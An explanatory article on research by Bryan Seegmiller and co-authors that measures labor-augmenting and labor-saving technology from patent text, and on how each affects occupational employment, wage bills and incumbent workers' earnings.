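# Bryan Seegmiller and co-authors on augmentation and automation as distinct forces

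## How patents are sorted into augmentation and automation

New technology can reduce or increase the demand for human work. Economists call it automation when machines take over tasks that people used to do, and augmentation when technology makes what people produce better or more varied, so that customers want more of it and employers need more workers. Automation is easier to study because a researcher can check whether a machine now does a task.

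Bryan Seegmiller is an economist who earned his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and joined the finance faculty of Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management in 2022. He has worked in two teams that measure augmentation and automation from the text of patents. *New Frontiers* (2024), written with David Autor and Caroline Chin of MIT and Anna Salomons of Utrecht University, studies US occupations from 1940 to 2018. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (2023), a working paper with Leonid Kogan and Lawrence Schmidt of MIT and Dimitris Papanikolaou of Northwestern, follows the earnings of individual workers since the early 1980s. The team revised it in November 2025.

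Kogan and colleagues devised the text-matching method, and Autor and colleagues adapted it, but the two teams separate augmentation from automation differently. Autor's team checks whether a patent resembles what an occupation produces or the tasks its workers perform, while Kogan's team divides the tasks into routine and non-routine ones.

### Tasks, labor demand and two opposing effects

Both teams treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, some of which a machine may be able to do. Labor demand is the amount of work employers want to buy from an occupation at a given wage. When it rises, employment, pay, or both can grow, so economists often look at a group's total pay, or wage bill, which is employment times average earnings.

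A new technology changes labor demand in two ways. The substitution effect is the change in how much of the work goes to people rather than machines. The scale effect is the change in how much customers buy because the technology makes the product cheaper or better.

Autor and colleagues build these channels into a model with two sectors, which stand in for occupations. Each sector makes its product from a range of tasks, ordered by how good people are at them relative to machines. Machines perform the tasks up to a threshold, I, and people perform the rest, up to the newest task, N. Automation raises I, which narrows the range left for people. Augmentation raises N, which adds a new task for people at the top of the range and removes an old task that machines were doing from the bottom.

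For augmentation, both effects work in the same direction, because people do a larger part of the work and the sector's output is worth more. For automation, they conflict. People do a smaller part of the work, but the sector becomes more productive and its product gets cheaper, so customers may buy enough extra to restore some or all of the lost jobs.

What settles the matter in the model is an assumption about consumers. Autor and colleagues give them Cobb-Douglas preferences, a standard mathematical form under which people spend a fixed share of their income on each product whatever happens to prices. The wage bill of a sector is then

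wage bill = s × β × Y,

where Y is total income, β is the fixed share of it that consumers spend on the sector, and s is the share of that spending that goes to labor. Automation lowers s and cannot touch β. Suppose customers spend $100 million a year on a sector and workers receive 60 percent of it. If automation cuts labor's share to 50 percent, the wage bill drops from $60 million to $50 million, however far the price falls. Now drop the assumption, and let customers respond to the lower price by spending $130 million. Half of that is $65 million, and the workers as a group have come out ahead.

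Autor and colleagues acknowledge this limit. If consumers readily switch between products, the effect of automation on employment in the sector becomes ambiguous, while augmentation raises employment either way. In the working paper that preceded the article, also titled *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2022) write that the assumption "could readily be relaxed" but that the evidence supports it, since employment did shrink where automation was heavy. The effect of augmentation also depends on consumer demand, though less heavily. Where households spend less on a product as it gets cheaper, as they tend to do with staple foods, the scale effect of higher productivity would work against augmented workers too.

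Kogan and colleagues use a different model, but the result depends on the same comparison. Cheaper or better capital lowers the pay for a task if capital replaces labor in that task more easily than customers expand their purchases of the task's output. If demand is more responsive, pay rises. Theory therefore gives a firm prediction for augmentation under fairly mild conditions, but researchers need data to determine whether automation raises or lowers pay.

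The models predict which occupations grow relative to others, and neither predicts mass unemployment. In the model by Autor and colleagues, the supply of labor is fixed, and workers who leave an automating sector find jobs in the other one.

### From patent text to exposure

Autor and colleagues define augmentation innovations as technologies that raise the "capabilities, quality, variety, or utility of the outputs of occupations", and automation innovations as technologies that substitute for the labor inputs of occupations. Patent offices don't record whether an invention meets either definition, so the team needed a stand-in text for each definition, one that describes what an occupation produces and another that describes what its workers do.

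For outputs, the team uses job titles from the US Census Bureau's alphabetical index of roughly 30,000, which clerks use to sort the answers people write on census forms into a few hundred broad occupations. The team treats a title such as "Technician, fingernail" as naming the service a worker sells. For inputs, it uses the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a Department of Labor reference work that describes the duties of each job in detail. It uses the 1939 edition for 1940–1980 and the 1977 edition for 1980–2018. The team deleted any job titles from these descriptions to keep outputs out of the text about inputs.

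The other source is the full text of every US utility patent (the ordinary kind, which protects how an invention works) issued from 1920 to 2018. The lawyers and engineers who write patents use different words from the labor statisticians who write job descriptions, so a method that counts shared words would miss most of the connections. *Measuring Document Similarity With Weighted Averages of Word Embeddings* (Seegmiller, Papanikolaou and Schmidt, 2022) describes a way to compare documents with very different vocabularies.

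A word embedding is a list of numbers that places a word in a space where words of related meaning lie close together. "Research" and "quantify" share no root and are not synonyms, yet each is among the three nearest neighbors of the other in one such space. Autor and colleagues take a ready-made set of embeddings, strip each document down to its nouns and verbs, and average the embeddings of the words that remain. The average is a weighted one. The weight of a word in a document is

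(occurrences of the word ÷ total words in the document) × log(number of documents ÷ number of documents that contain the word).

A word that appears in every document gets a weight of zero, since the logarithm of one is zero. A word that one document uses often and others rarely counts for a lot. Each patent and each occupation thus ends up as a single vector, and the team compares any two vectors, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

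cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|).

The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It does not depend on length, so a forty-page patent can match a short list of job titles.

Some patents, such as chemical ones, use such technical language that they score low against every occupation. To correct for this, the team subtracts the patent's median score across all occupations from each of its scores. They then rank all patent-occupation pairs within a decade and keep the top 15 percent as links. Other cutoffs, from the top 20 percent to the top 1 percent, gave similar results, although the signal weakened somewhat at the strictest ones.

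The last step is to add up the links, weighting each linked patent by its citations from other patents divided by the average for patents issued in the same year, so that influential inventions count more. The logarithm of the total is the occupation's exposure to augmentation or automation in that period. This measure is based on texts and does not show whether any employer bought or used the technology.

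Autor and colleagues stress that the procedure is the same for both measures apart from the occupational text. They use job titles to measure augmentation exposure and task descriptions to measure automation exposure. Any difference in how the two exposures relate to jobs therefore has to come from the difference between titles and tasks. In their analysis of employment and pay, however, they add industry titles to the job titles, so that augmentation exposure varies across industries within an occupation. Automation exposure stays the same across industries because the dictionary has no equivalent text for them.

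If the shared cutoff turns 15 percent of pairs into links under each measure in every decade, the number of augmentation links will roughly equal the number of automation links, whatever inventors have been doing. Average exposure across occupations from 1940 to 2018 is almost identical, at 9.85 for augmentation and 9.84 for automation on the logarithmic scale. Researchers can therefore use the measures to rank occupations, but not to determine whether the economy as a whole received more of one kind of technology than the other.

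### The definitions on trial

In 1999 the US patent office granted a patent for a "Method of strengthening and repairing fingernails". The procedure classifies it as augmenting personal appearance workers, a broad occupation that includes fingernail technicians, because the patent and that job title are both about fingernails. A new treatment would plausibly give technicians more to sell, but a patent for a kit that let customers repair their nails at home would match the job title just as closely, and the kit would take business away from salons.

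A 1979 patent for a "Wash-and-wear coat" counts as automation for laundry and dry cleaning workers because its text resembles their tasks. The direction of the effect seems right, since a coat that its owner can wash at home does not need professional cleaning. But the coat removes the need for the task, whereas in the model capital takes the task over. A 1976 patent for an "Automatic mail processing apparatus", which the procedure links to mail and paper handlers, fits the definition of automation more closely.

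The same patent can count as augmentation for one occupation and automation for another. Among patents issued between 2000 and 2018, "Methods and apparatus for storing confidential information" counts as augmentation for computer scientists and systems analysts and as automation for billing clerks. A system for healthcare administrative transactions augments the work of computer scientists and automates the work of health record technicians. Autor and colleagues expect computer scientists to use such inventions to automate the clerks' tasks. Augmentation and automation therefore describe how a technology relates to a particular occupation, so it makes little sense to ask whether data storage is an augmenting technology in general. A patent can also count as both or neither for a single occupation.

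Some matches are less persuasive. The patents listed as automating billing clerks include an "Authentication device" and a method for secure transport of data through intermediary nodes, neither of which has an obvious effect on a clerk's work. One of the closest automation matches for computer scientists in the 1980s is a circuit that corrects color errors in video signals. It seems to qualify because words like "input", "output" and "signal" are similar to those in a programmer's job description. One of the matches that Autor and colleagues print as illustrations pairs jewelers with an industrial drill bit that has diamond cutting elements.

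A single error of this kind changes little, because most occupations are linked to dozens of patents in a decade, and some to thousands. Random errors mostly add noise to the measure and pull estimated effects toward zero. Systematic errors are more worrying, and the most likely one is misclassifying augmentation patents as automation patents, or the reverse.

### Why the two exposures rise together

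Occupations with high augmentation exposure also tend to have high automation exposure. The employment-weighted correlation across occupations is 0.63 for 1940–1980 and 0.74 for 1980–2018, so one exposure accounts for about 40 percent of the variation in the other in the earlier period and about 55 percent in the later one.

Autor and colleagues expected augmentation and automation to be correlated. In their model, rising demand for what an occupation produces makes every improvement in that work more profitable, so entrepreneurs introduce new products and services as well as machines that replace labor. Many technologies also have both an automating and an augmenting component. The correlation would then reflect how innovation works. But it may also reflect the procedure, which Autor and colleagues acknowledge in a parenthesis separates the two imperfectly. Both measures use the same patents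 and embeddings, and an occupation's job titles and task descriptions share a lot of vocabulary. For computer scientists, "computer" and "system" are among the strongest matching terms for both measures.

The correlation alone is not enough to choose between the readings, but automation exposure and augmentation exposure also predict opposite changes in employment. If automation exposure were just a less precise measure of augmentation exposure, it should predict the same changes, only less precisely. The employment results therefore rule out the extreme version of the objection, that there is no real distinction in the data, but they don't show that the two are cleanly separated.

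The demand explanation also has a weakness. Autor and colleagues estimate how changes in the population's age structure shifted demand across occupations after 1980, and they find that this shift was essentially uncorrelated with augmentation exposure. If demand drives invention, we would expect some correlation. But the test is weak, because aging raised demand for housekeepers, waiters and practical nurses, whose work gives inventors relatively little to patent. Both explanations are probably partly right, though nobody has measured how much each contributes.

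Occupations that differ in their exposure to augmentation and automation make it possible to identify the separate effects of the two forces. Between 1940 and 1980, elevator operators, typesetters and telegraph operators were far more exposed to automation than to augmentation, while civil engineers, aeronautical engineers and shipping clerks were far more exposed to augmentation. After 1980, machinists and cabinetmakers were more exposed to automation, and industrial engineers were more exposed to augmentation. Assemblers of electrical equipment scored high on both measures, and the clergy scored low on both.

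### What patents miss, and how breakthroughs help

Patents are the most detailed record of invention that covers the whole period, but they are incomplete. Firms keep some inventions as trade secrets, so patents over-represent technologies that are hard to hide. Patent dates also show only roughly when firms start using a technology. Kogan and colleagues, who also have no direct data on adoption, point out that a firm may use its invention before the patent office grants the patent, while other firms may adopt it years later.

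Citations are harder to use for the early decades because the patent office began to record them consistently only after 1947, according to an American Economic Association research summary. Inventors and examiners also decide partly for themselves which patents to cite. Autor and colleagues report that their results look the same without citation weights, which largely resolves this concern. They address the age of the task descriptions less fully. A patent from 2017 counts as automation if it resembles what workers did in 1977, so the measure can miss machines that replace newer tasks.

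Both teams also distinguish major inventions from minor ones. *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2021) defines a breakthrough patent as one whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. Both teams take the top 10 percent of patents on a score that combines these two properties. Kogan and colleagues build their exposure measures from breakthroughs alone, whereas Autor and colleagues count all patents and use breakthroughs to help estimate causal effects.

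A plain correlation between exposure and jobs can mislead because rising demand for an occupation can attract workers and inventors at the same time. An instrumental variable estimate avoids this problem by using only the variation in exposure that an outside source predicts. Here the source is breakthroughs from two decades earlier, and the estimate assumes that nobody could have timed them to suit the later job market. The breakthroughs are a fairly strong predictor. Within a field of technology, 10 percent more breakthroughs go with about 4 percent more patents twenty years later, but breakthroughs show no relation to the number of patents in the field a decade before them.

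## Opposite effects on employment and total pay in occupations

### Where new job titles appear

Autor and colleagues use the Census Bureau's index of job titles to identify new work and measure augmentation. Clerks who code census forms report titles that they repeatedly find missing from the index, and managers decide whether each is distinct and common enough to add. The Bureau added "Mental-health counselor" in 1970, "Artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "Sommelier" in 2010. People did all three jobs before then, but too few for the Bureau to list the titles separately. The team compared successive editions and removed rewordings, such as "Software applications developer" when "Software developer" was already listed. This left about 28,000 new titles from 1940 to 2018.

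By this count, about 60 percent of US employment in 2018 was in job titles that the Bureau had added since 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent in production work. These figures are rough, because the Bureau does not publish how many people hold each title. The team assumes that if 30 percent of an occupation's titles are new, 30 percent of its workers hold them. This assumption can be checked against records from 1940, which show what each person wrote on the form. An occupation whose share of new titles was 10 points higher had only about 4 points more of its workers in new titles. The true difference was probably larger, since people with specialized jobs often write down a general title, but 60 percent may still be too high. The figure also does not measure how many jobs technology created, because many new titles are specialties that split off from older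 jobs, and many of the people who hold them would otherwise have worked under an older title.

Before 1980, new job titles appeared in much the same occupations where people already worked, including production and clerical jobs. After 1980, they became rarer in those middle-paid occupations. New work shifted to the professions for college graduates and mostly to low-paid personal and health services for people without a college education.

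The team tests whether an occupation's exposure to augmentation and automation predicts how many new titles it gains in a decade. They hold constant the occupation's share of employment and compare it only with others in the same broad group, such as clerical work. The coefficient on augmentation is 21.02, so 10 percent more augmentation exposure goes with about 2.1 percent more new titles. Its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, is 3.54, and the true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate. The coefficient on automation, 2.35 with a standard error of 4.07, is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Instrumental variable estimates, which rely on earlier breakthroughs, show a similar pattern.

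The result could be circular, because the team measures augmentation with the same index it uses to count new titles. An occupation that gains many titles also gains text for patents to match. The team therefore removed the new titles before matching the patents, and the coefficient barely changed, to 19.47. They also replaced their count with one that the economist Jeffrey Lin had compiled largely from a different source, the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*. For 1980–2000, this gave coefficients of 18.68 for augmentation and almost exactly zero for automation, so circularity explains little of the result.

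Trade and demographic change also affect how much new work appears. Occupations that faced more import competition from China after 1990 gained fewer new job titles, although they had shown no clear shortfall in the previous two decades. Occupations gained more new titles when changes in the population's age structure raised demand for them.

### Employment within industries

An occupation can gain new titles and still shrink, so the team also estimates the effect on employment directly:

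100 × Δln(E) = β₁ × augmentation exposure + β₂ × automation exposure + industry effects + broad occupation effects + error.

E is employment in one occupation within one industry, such as machinists in aircraft manufacturing, and the left-hand side is roughly its percentage growth per decade. There are 33,900 observations, each covering either 1940–1980 or 1980–2018. The industry effects, which differ between the two periods, absorb anything that changed employment across a whole industry, so the coefficients depend only on whether some occupations in an industry grew faster than others. For example, if imports eliminated half of the jobs across the textile industry, that would not change the estimated effect of any technology.

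Ordinary regressions give estimates of 1.36 for augmentation (standard error 0.22) and −1.00 for automation (0.40). For the instrumental variable estimates, the team uses whether each occupation in an industry had more than the median number of links to breakthrough patents from two decades earlier. They control for whether it was above the median in links to all patents at that time, so that they compare occupations with similar overall exposure to patents but different exposure to breakthroughs.

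The instrumental variable estimates are 3.63 (0.96) for augmentation and −4.21 (0.93) for automation. In an occupation with 100,000 workers, 10 percent higher exposure to augmentation adds about 0.36 percent to employment over a decade, or 360 jobs, relative to an otherwise similar occupation. The same increase in exposure to automation removes about 0.42 percent, or 420 jobs. If both increase together, the net loss is 60 jobs, which is too small to distinguish from zero, so an occupation can receive a lot of new technology and hardly change in size.

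Some occupations have thousands of times the exposure of others. An occupation with ten times the augmentation exposure of another, and the same automation exposure, would grow about 9 percent more per decade, or about 9 percent less if it had ten times the automation exposure instead.

The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. The instrumental variable estimates are about three to four times as large as the ordinary ones. Autor and colleagues suggest that errors in matching patents to occupations pull the ordinary estimates toward zero, which is plausible. They add that the ordinary estimates generally fall within the 95 percent confidence bands of the instrumental variable ones, but their main employment estimates do not. For augmentation, the ordinary estimate is 1.36 and the band runs from about 1.7 to 5.5. For automation, the ordinary estimate is −1.00 and the band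 runs from about −6.0 to −2.4. The instrumental variable estimates could also be too large. If firms were still adopting the earlier breakthroughs decades later, the method would attribute some of the effect of those breakthroughs to newer patents.

The opposite signs for employment count against the objection that automation exposure is only a noisy measure of augmentation exposure, but the results for new titles fit the objection fairly well. Automation exposure predicts new titles when it is the only measure in the regression, but not once the team adds augmentation exposure.

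In an appendix table, the coefficient on automation exposure is −1.76, with a standard error of 0.27, when augmentation exposure is left out of the regression. The negative sign therefore does not depend on one measure correcting errors in the other. When the comparison is limited to occupations of the same broad type, the coefficient shrinks to about −0.5 and is no longer clearly different from zero. Even then, there is no sign that automation exposure predicts growth, as it should if it were a noisy measure of augmentation.

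### Total pay and pay per worker

The wage bill moves in the same direction as employment. Its instrumental variable estimates are 4.04 for augmentation (0.98) and −3.43 for automation (0.97). The change in average pay is the wage bill estimate minus the employment estimate. For 10 percent more augmentation exposure, the wage bill rises by 0.40 percent and employment by 0.36 percent, so average pay rises by about 0.04 percent. For 10 percent more automation exposure, the wage bill falls by 0.34 percent and employment by 0.42 percent, so average pay rises by about 0.08 percent.

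The remaining workers did not necessarily get a raise. Suppose a workshop employs ten machinists at $30 an hour and ten trainees at $20. If it lets the trainees go, average pay rises from $25 to $30, although nobody earns more than before. Other research has found that shrinking occupations tend to keep their more experienced and better-paid workers, while growing ones hire people who earn less.

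To correct for this, the team predicts each worker's hourly wage from schooling, age, race and gender, and compares actual pay with the prediction. The adjusted wage bill estimates are 4.36 for augmentation (1.00) and −3.90 for automation (0.99). When augmentation exposure is 10 percent higher, the adjusted wage bill rises by about 0.43 percent and employment by 0.36 percent, so pay for comparable workers rises by about 0.07 percent. Automation still does not reduce the wage bill by more than it reduces employment, so it lowers the number of jobs in an occupation with no sign of a cut in pay per worker.

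The gain of 0.07 percent is tiny compared with the standard errors of about 0.10 percent on each of the two estimates it is the difference between. The team does not report a standard error for the difference and treats the gain only as a hint that new work pays better. In the 1940 records, people in newly listed titles also earned about 6 percent more than similar people in the same occupation, though they may have had skills that the census did not record. The adjustment cannot show what happened to any individual's pay, because the team compares whoever held the jobs in each census year.

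The pay results also help show whether employment changed because employers wanted more workers or because more people wanted the jobs. More applicants would push pay down, but employment and adjusted pay both rose in augmented occupations, so higher demand is the better explanation. The evidence that automation reduced demand is slightly weaker. The team's model implies that demand fell if the wage bill fell by at least as much as employment. The estimated fall in the wage bill is slightly smaller than that in employment, but the difference is small relative to the standard errors.

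### Has automation become more harmful since 1980?

In the abstract of the published article, Autor and colleagues also claim that automation's negative effects on labor demand "have intensified in the past four decades", while augmentation's positive effects have not. The employment estimates for the two periods are below, with standard errors in brackets.

| | 1940–1980 | 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|
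| Augmentation, ordinary regression | 2.12 (0.38) | 0.78 (0.23) |
| Automation, ordinary regression | −0.27 (0.64) | −1.98 (0.46) |
| Augmentation, instrumental variable | 5.24 (2.42) | 2.79 (0.93) |
| Automation, instrumental variable | −2.79 (2.95) | −5.07 (0.92) |

Every row shifts toward less benefit or more harm in the later period. In the ordinary regressions, the changes are fairly clear. If we treat the two periods as independent samples, the drop in benefit from augmentation is about three times its standard error, and the increase in harm from automation is a little over twice its standard error. In the instrumental variable estimates, both changes are smaller than one standard error. These estimates are so imprecise for the earlier period that automation could have done no harm then, or more harm than it did later.

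Without the controls for broad occupation, the ordinary estimate for automation goes from −1.47 to −3.86, a clearer change than with them. The estimate for augmentation falls only from 1.85 to 1.27, which could be due to chance. The evidence that automation has become more harmful is therefore stronger than the evidence that augmentation has become less helpful, but it comes from the regressions that are more open to bias. The abstract's wording on augmentation is consistent with these estimates, none of which suggests that the benefit of augmentation has grown.

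Autor and colleagues are more cautious in the article, where they write that their exposure measures "lack sufficient cardinality to draw definitive conclusions". The measures can rank occupations within a period, but a 10 percent difference in exposure may not represent the same amount of technology in 1955 as in 1995. The data for the two periods use different task descriptions and job titles, and the later data divide the workforce into 306 occupations instead of 166. These differences could account for some of the apparent change.

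### Why places can gain when occupations lose

Mann and Püttmann (2023), in *Benign Effects of Automation*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion about automation. They classified 560 patents by hand, trained an algorithm on them, and used it to sort all 5 million US patents from 1976 to 2014 into automation and non-automation. They assigned the patents to the industries likely to use them, and the industries to 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties that approximate local labor markets. A zone has high exposure if many of its people work in industries with many automation patents.

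Over five years, a one-unit increase in this exposure raises the share of adults with a job by 0.36 percentage points (standard error 0.125), about a quarter of the average five-year increase. The estimate uses patents from foreigners, universities and governments as an outside source of variation, because these inventors are less likely to be responding to US labor markets. The gain comes entirely from jobs outside manufacturing. The effect on manufacturing jobs is close to zero, and it turns negative in the few zones with the highest share of routine manufacturing work.

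Autor and colleagues reply in a footnote that the findings are not directly comparable, since one study follows places and the other follows occupations. This answer is good but incomplete. If an accounting firm automates its typing and a typist becomes a receptionist in the same town, the number of typists falls but the town's total employment stays the same. The town may even gain jobs if the firm cuts its prices and attracts more clients.

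The footnote doesn't mention a difference in definitions that may matter just as much. Mann and Püttmann count any device that carries out a process independently as automation, whether or not it replaces workers. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, they give printers and adaptive cruise control as examples of automation that may not take over an existing human task. Some of these inventions would count as augmentation in the other study. This broader group could therefore have a positive effect even if patents that resemble workers' tasks have a negative one.

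The growth of services alone does not explain why the studies differ, because Autor and colleagues find that automation also reduces employment in exposed occupations outside manufacturing, with an estimate of −3.68 (0.70). Services as a whole can expand while particular service occupations shrink. The two studies broadly agree on timing. Mann and Püttmann find that the gains in total employment are concentrated before the mid-1990s and that automation harms manufacturing employment more after 2000.

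### Relative effects and the national number of jobs

These coefficients measure how occupations did relative to others in the same industry, so multiplying them by each occupation's exposure and adding up the results does not give the number of jobs that technology has created or destroyed. The regressions remove whatever happened to an industry as a whole, including any jobs that a technology added or eliminated across all of its occupations. The coefficient is the same whether an automated occupation shrinks by 4 percent while the others stay the same size, or it stays the same size while the others grow by 4 percent, even though employment falls in the first case and rises in the second. Mann and Püttmann's estimates have the same limit, because they measure how zones did relative to one another.

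Adding up the estimates for each occupation would also count some workers twice. Suppose two occupations have 1,000 workers each, and automation causes 20 people to leave the first and join the second. The first shrinks by 2 percent and the second grows by 2 percent, so the regression shows a gap of 4 percentage points. Applying that gap to the first occupation would suggest a loss of 40 jobs, but only 20 people moved and total employment is still 2,000. The two-sector model by Autor and colleagues works this way.

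## Why experienced workers can lose from labor-augmenting technology

An occupation's wage bill can grow without benefiting the people who already work in it, because the extra money can go to people who join later. Kogan and colleagues can tell the two groups apart because they follow individual workers for years after a new technology arrives, including those who leave the occupation. They find that labor-augmenting technology raises an occupation's employment and total pay, but that workers already in the occupation earn slightly less on average than they otherwise would, with the largest losses among older and better-paid workers.

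### Routine and non-routine tasks

Kogan's team treated each of the about 90,000 sentences in the job descriptions of the 1991 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* as a task. They asked the language model GPT-4 to label each task. The prompt defined a routine task as one that follows explicit rules, so that a programmer could write out every step for a machine. GPT-4 labeled 62 percent of the tasks routine, 15 percent non-routine and 22 percent a mixture. The team counted the mixed tasks as non-routine.

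They then compare the text of breakthrough patents with each set of tasks. They treat a patent close to an occupation's routine tasks as labor-saving, assuming a machine can do such tasks alone. They treat a patent close to its non-routine tasks as labor-augmenting, assuming people still do the work but with better tools. An occupation can be matched to both kinds. In slides for an earlier draft, Kogan and colleagues match the routine tasks of computer programmers to a patent for software that installs licensed programs, and the programmers' non-routine tasks to a patent for a way to train neural networks.

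This dividing line can give a patent the opposite label from the one Autor and colleagues would use. "Process for amplifying nucleic acid sequences" is a patent on the polymerase chain reaction, which copies a small sample of DNA many times. Kogan's team would classify it as augmenting biochemists, because it resembles their non-routine tasks, and as saving the labor of medical laboratory technicians, because it resembles their routine ones. Autor and colleagues would count a close match with either group's tasks as automation. They would count the patent as augmenting biochemists only if it also resembled their job titles.

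"Augmentation" therefore means help with the harder parts of a job in one study and a better or more varied product in the other. For example, Kogan's team matches a system for estimating construction costs to architects' non-routine tasks. The system helps the architect even if the client gets the same building. Both studies find that augmentation raises employment and automation lowers it, but they test different definitions of augmentation.

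The labels depend on GPT-4's judgment. The share of tasks it labeled routine in each occupation has a correlation of 0.81 with an established index by the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, so the labels are broadly conventional. Kogan and colleagues acknowledge that today's technology may have influenced GPT-4's answers. If GPT-4 called a task routine because machines have since taken it over, the labor-saving measure would seem to predict losses better than it does. The team also asked GPT-4 how long each task takes to learn and replaced the routine tasks with those that take less than three months. This question leaves less room for hindsight, and the results were similar.

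According to their slides, Kogan and colleagues also checked the matches on a random sample of 10,000 patents. They asked GPT-4 whether each invention could perform some of an occupation's tasks. It answered yes for 86 percent of the occupations whose routine tasks were closest to the patent and for 4 percent of the most distant ones. For non-routine tasks, they asked whether the invention could make workers more productive, and GPT-4 answered yes for 83 percent of the closest occupations and 10 percent of the most distant. These results show that the matches pick up real connections. But the team did not ask whether inventions close to non-routine tasks could also replace the workers, which would have been a harder test of the labels.

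### How the team calculates exposure

A worker's exposure to each type of technology is the share of the occupation's tasks that are of the matching type, multiplied by the logarithm of one plus the total similarity of new breakthroughs to those tasks:

ξⱼ(k, o, t) = θⱼ(o) × log(1 + Σ ρⱼ(o, b)).

Here j is either routine or non-routine, and θ is the share of tasks of that type in occupation o. The sum covers every breakthrough patent b granted to firms in industry k in year t. The similarity score, ρ, runs from 0 to 1, and the team sets it to zero for the 80 percent of patent-occupation pairs that are least similar.

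Suppose 60 percent of a clerk's tasks are routine, and the similarity scores of this year's patents add up to 9 for the routine tasks and 4 for the others. Exposure to labor-saving technology is 0.6 × log(10), or about 1.4, and exposure to labor-augmenting technology is 0.4 × log(5), or about 0.6. A clerk in an industry whose firms received no breakthrough patents this year has zero exposure to both. Just under half of all combinations of occupation and industry are in that position in a given year.

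Earlier research often used only the routine share, which measures how much of a job machines could take over. This formula also depends on whether the relevant inventions exist yet. Order clerks always had many routine tasks, but their exposure to labor-saving technology rose sharply only in the 1990s, when firms patented systems for online shopping. Their hourly wages then fell by about 20 percent relative to those of other clerks.

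### When better technology raises pay for a task

In the model that Kogan and colleagues use, new technology makes capital cheaper for a given quality. Capital here includes software and production methods as well as machines. The direct effect on pay for a task is

change in pay = (ψ − ν) ÷ (ν + ζ) × Γ × ε,

where ε is the fall in the price of capital. Γ is how strongly that fall reduces the cost of the task, and ζ is how strongly the supply of labor responds to pay. All three are positive, so the direction of the effect depends on ψ and ν.

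The elasticity of demand, ψ, is the percentage by which purchases of the task's output rise when that output becomes 1 percent cheaper. The elasticity of substitution, ν, is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of capital to labor when capital becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labor. Pay for the task rises if ψ is larger than ν and falls if ψ is smaller.

The team's calibrated value of ψ is about 1.2. For routine tasks, ν is about 1.7, so ψ − ν is −0.5 and pay falls when capital gets cheaper. For non-routine tasks, ν is about 0.9, so the difference is 0.3 and pay rises. With the team's values for the other terms, a 10 percent fall in the price of capital lowers routine-task pay by about 0.3 percent and raises non-routine-task pay by about the same amount.

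The team chose these values to reproduce its own estimates for earnings, employment and productivity, so they are not independent evidence for the model. They do show that one set of plausible values can fit most of the results.

### What happened to occupations and their workers

The table gives the estimated percentage effect of moving from the median to the 90th percentile of exposure, with standard errors in brackets. The instrumental variable estimates use only the part of exposure that the team can predict from breakthroughs in other technology fields 5 to 20 years earlier.

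| | Labor-saving, ordinary regression | Labor-saving, instrumental variable | Labor-augmenting, ordinary regression | Labor-augmenting, instrumental variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage bill, 10 years | −4.6 (1.2) | −4.3 (2.1) | 9.1 (1.8) | 6.7 (3.2) |
| Employment, 10 years | −3.9 (1.1) | −2.7 (1.9) | 8.3 (1.8) | 7.1 (3.1) |
| Average earnings, 10 years | −0.7 (0.3) | −1.7 (0.6) | 0.8 (0.5) | −0.4 (0.9) |
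| Incumbents' earnings, 5 years | −2.1 (0.3) | −2.3 (0.5) | −1.3 (0.5) | −1.2 (0.9) |
| Entrants' earnings relative to incumbents, 5 years | 0.3 (1.0) | 1.9 (2.1) | 4.1 (1.6) | 6.8 (3.9) |

The first three rows come from census data on occupations within industries from 1980 to about 2010. Labor-saving technology reduces the wage bill by 4.6 percent over a decade, and labor-augmenting technology raises it by 9.1 percent. Both changes come mostly from employment. Average earnings barely respond to labor-augmenting technology, which is surprising if it makes workers more productive.

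To see how individual workers differed from the average, the team linked wages from tax records to occupations from a government survey. The data cover about 2.8 million person-years from 1981 to 2016 for workers aged 25 to 55, and the main estimates for incumbents use about 1.2 million of these. The team compared each worker's average earnings in the five years after a technology arrived with their average in the three years up to its arrival. They controlled for age, past earnings, and anything that affected a whole occupation or industry in that year.

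Incumbents lose from both types of technology. Depending on the controls, the ordinary estimates range from 1.7 to 2.1 percent of five-year earnings for labor-saving technology and from 0.6 to 1.3 percent for labor-augmenting technology. The paper's text gives larger losses, 2.2 to 2.9 percent and 1 to 1.7 percent, but these do not match its table. The team used the table's figures to calibrate the model, so they are safer to use. For someone who earns $50,000 a year, about the median in the data, losses of 2.1 and 1.3 percent come to roughly $5,200 and $3,300 over five years. The percentage losses are slightly larger over ten years, so workers do not seem to recover quickly.

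Labor-saving technology reduces individual workers' earnings by more than it reduces their occupation's average earnings, even though the average covers ten years. When low-paid workers leave the occupation, the average can fall less than it otherwise would. And if someone leaves for a worse job, the lower pay counts in that person's tax records but not in the old occupation's average.

New entrants help explain why average earnings hold steady under labor-augmenting technology while incumbents lose. The team matched people about to enter an occupation and industry with incumbents of the same gender and similar age, education and earnings rank, then compared the entrants' later earnings with the incumbents' earnings before the technology arrived. Higher exposure to labor-augmenting technology raised entrants' relative earnings by 2.4 to 4.1 percent in the ordinary regressions. Labor-saving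 technology had no clear effect on entrants, perhaps because people move into a shrinking occupation only if it pays as well as their alternatives.

The evidence on entrants is weaker than that on incumbents. Only about 57,500 observations meet the conditions, and the survey does not show exactly when people change occupation. Entrants also choose to move, so if labor-augmenting technology attracts unusually able people, the team would mistake some of their ability for an effect of the technology. Controls for earlier earnings reduce this problem but do not remove it. A general tendency to switch jobs for good offers would not explain the result, because it would raise entrants' pay at every level of exposure.

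### Skills tied to one generation of technology

Kogan and colleagues explain the pattern with vintage-specific human capital, skill that is useful with one generation of technology and loses value when the next arrives. For example, an architect might spend twenty years learning to estimate building costs by hand. Cost-estimating software makes architects more productive, so firms want more of them, but it also removes much of this architect's advantage over a recent graduate who knows the software.

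The team adds this loss of skill to the model. In the calibrated model, moving from the median to the 90th percentile of exposure to labor-augmenting technology raises pay for a given amount of skill by 4.5 percent. Entrants with up-to-date skills receive the full increase. The average incumbent loses about 5.8 percent of their effective skill, so their earnings fall by 1.3 percent.

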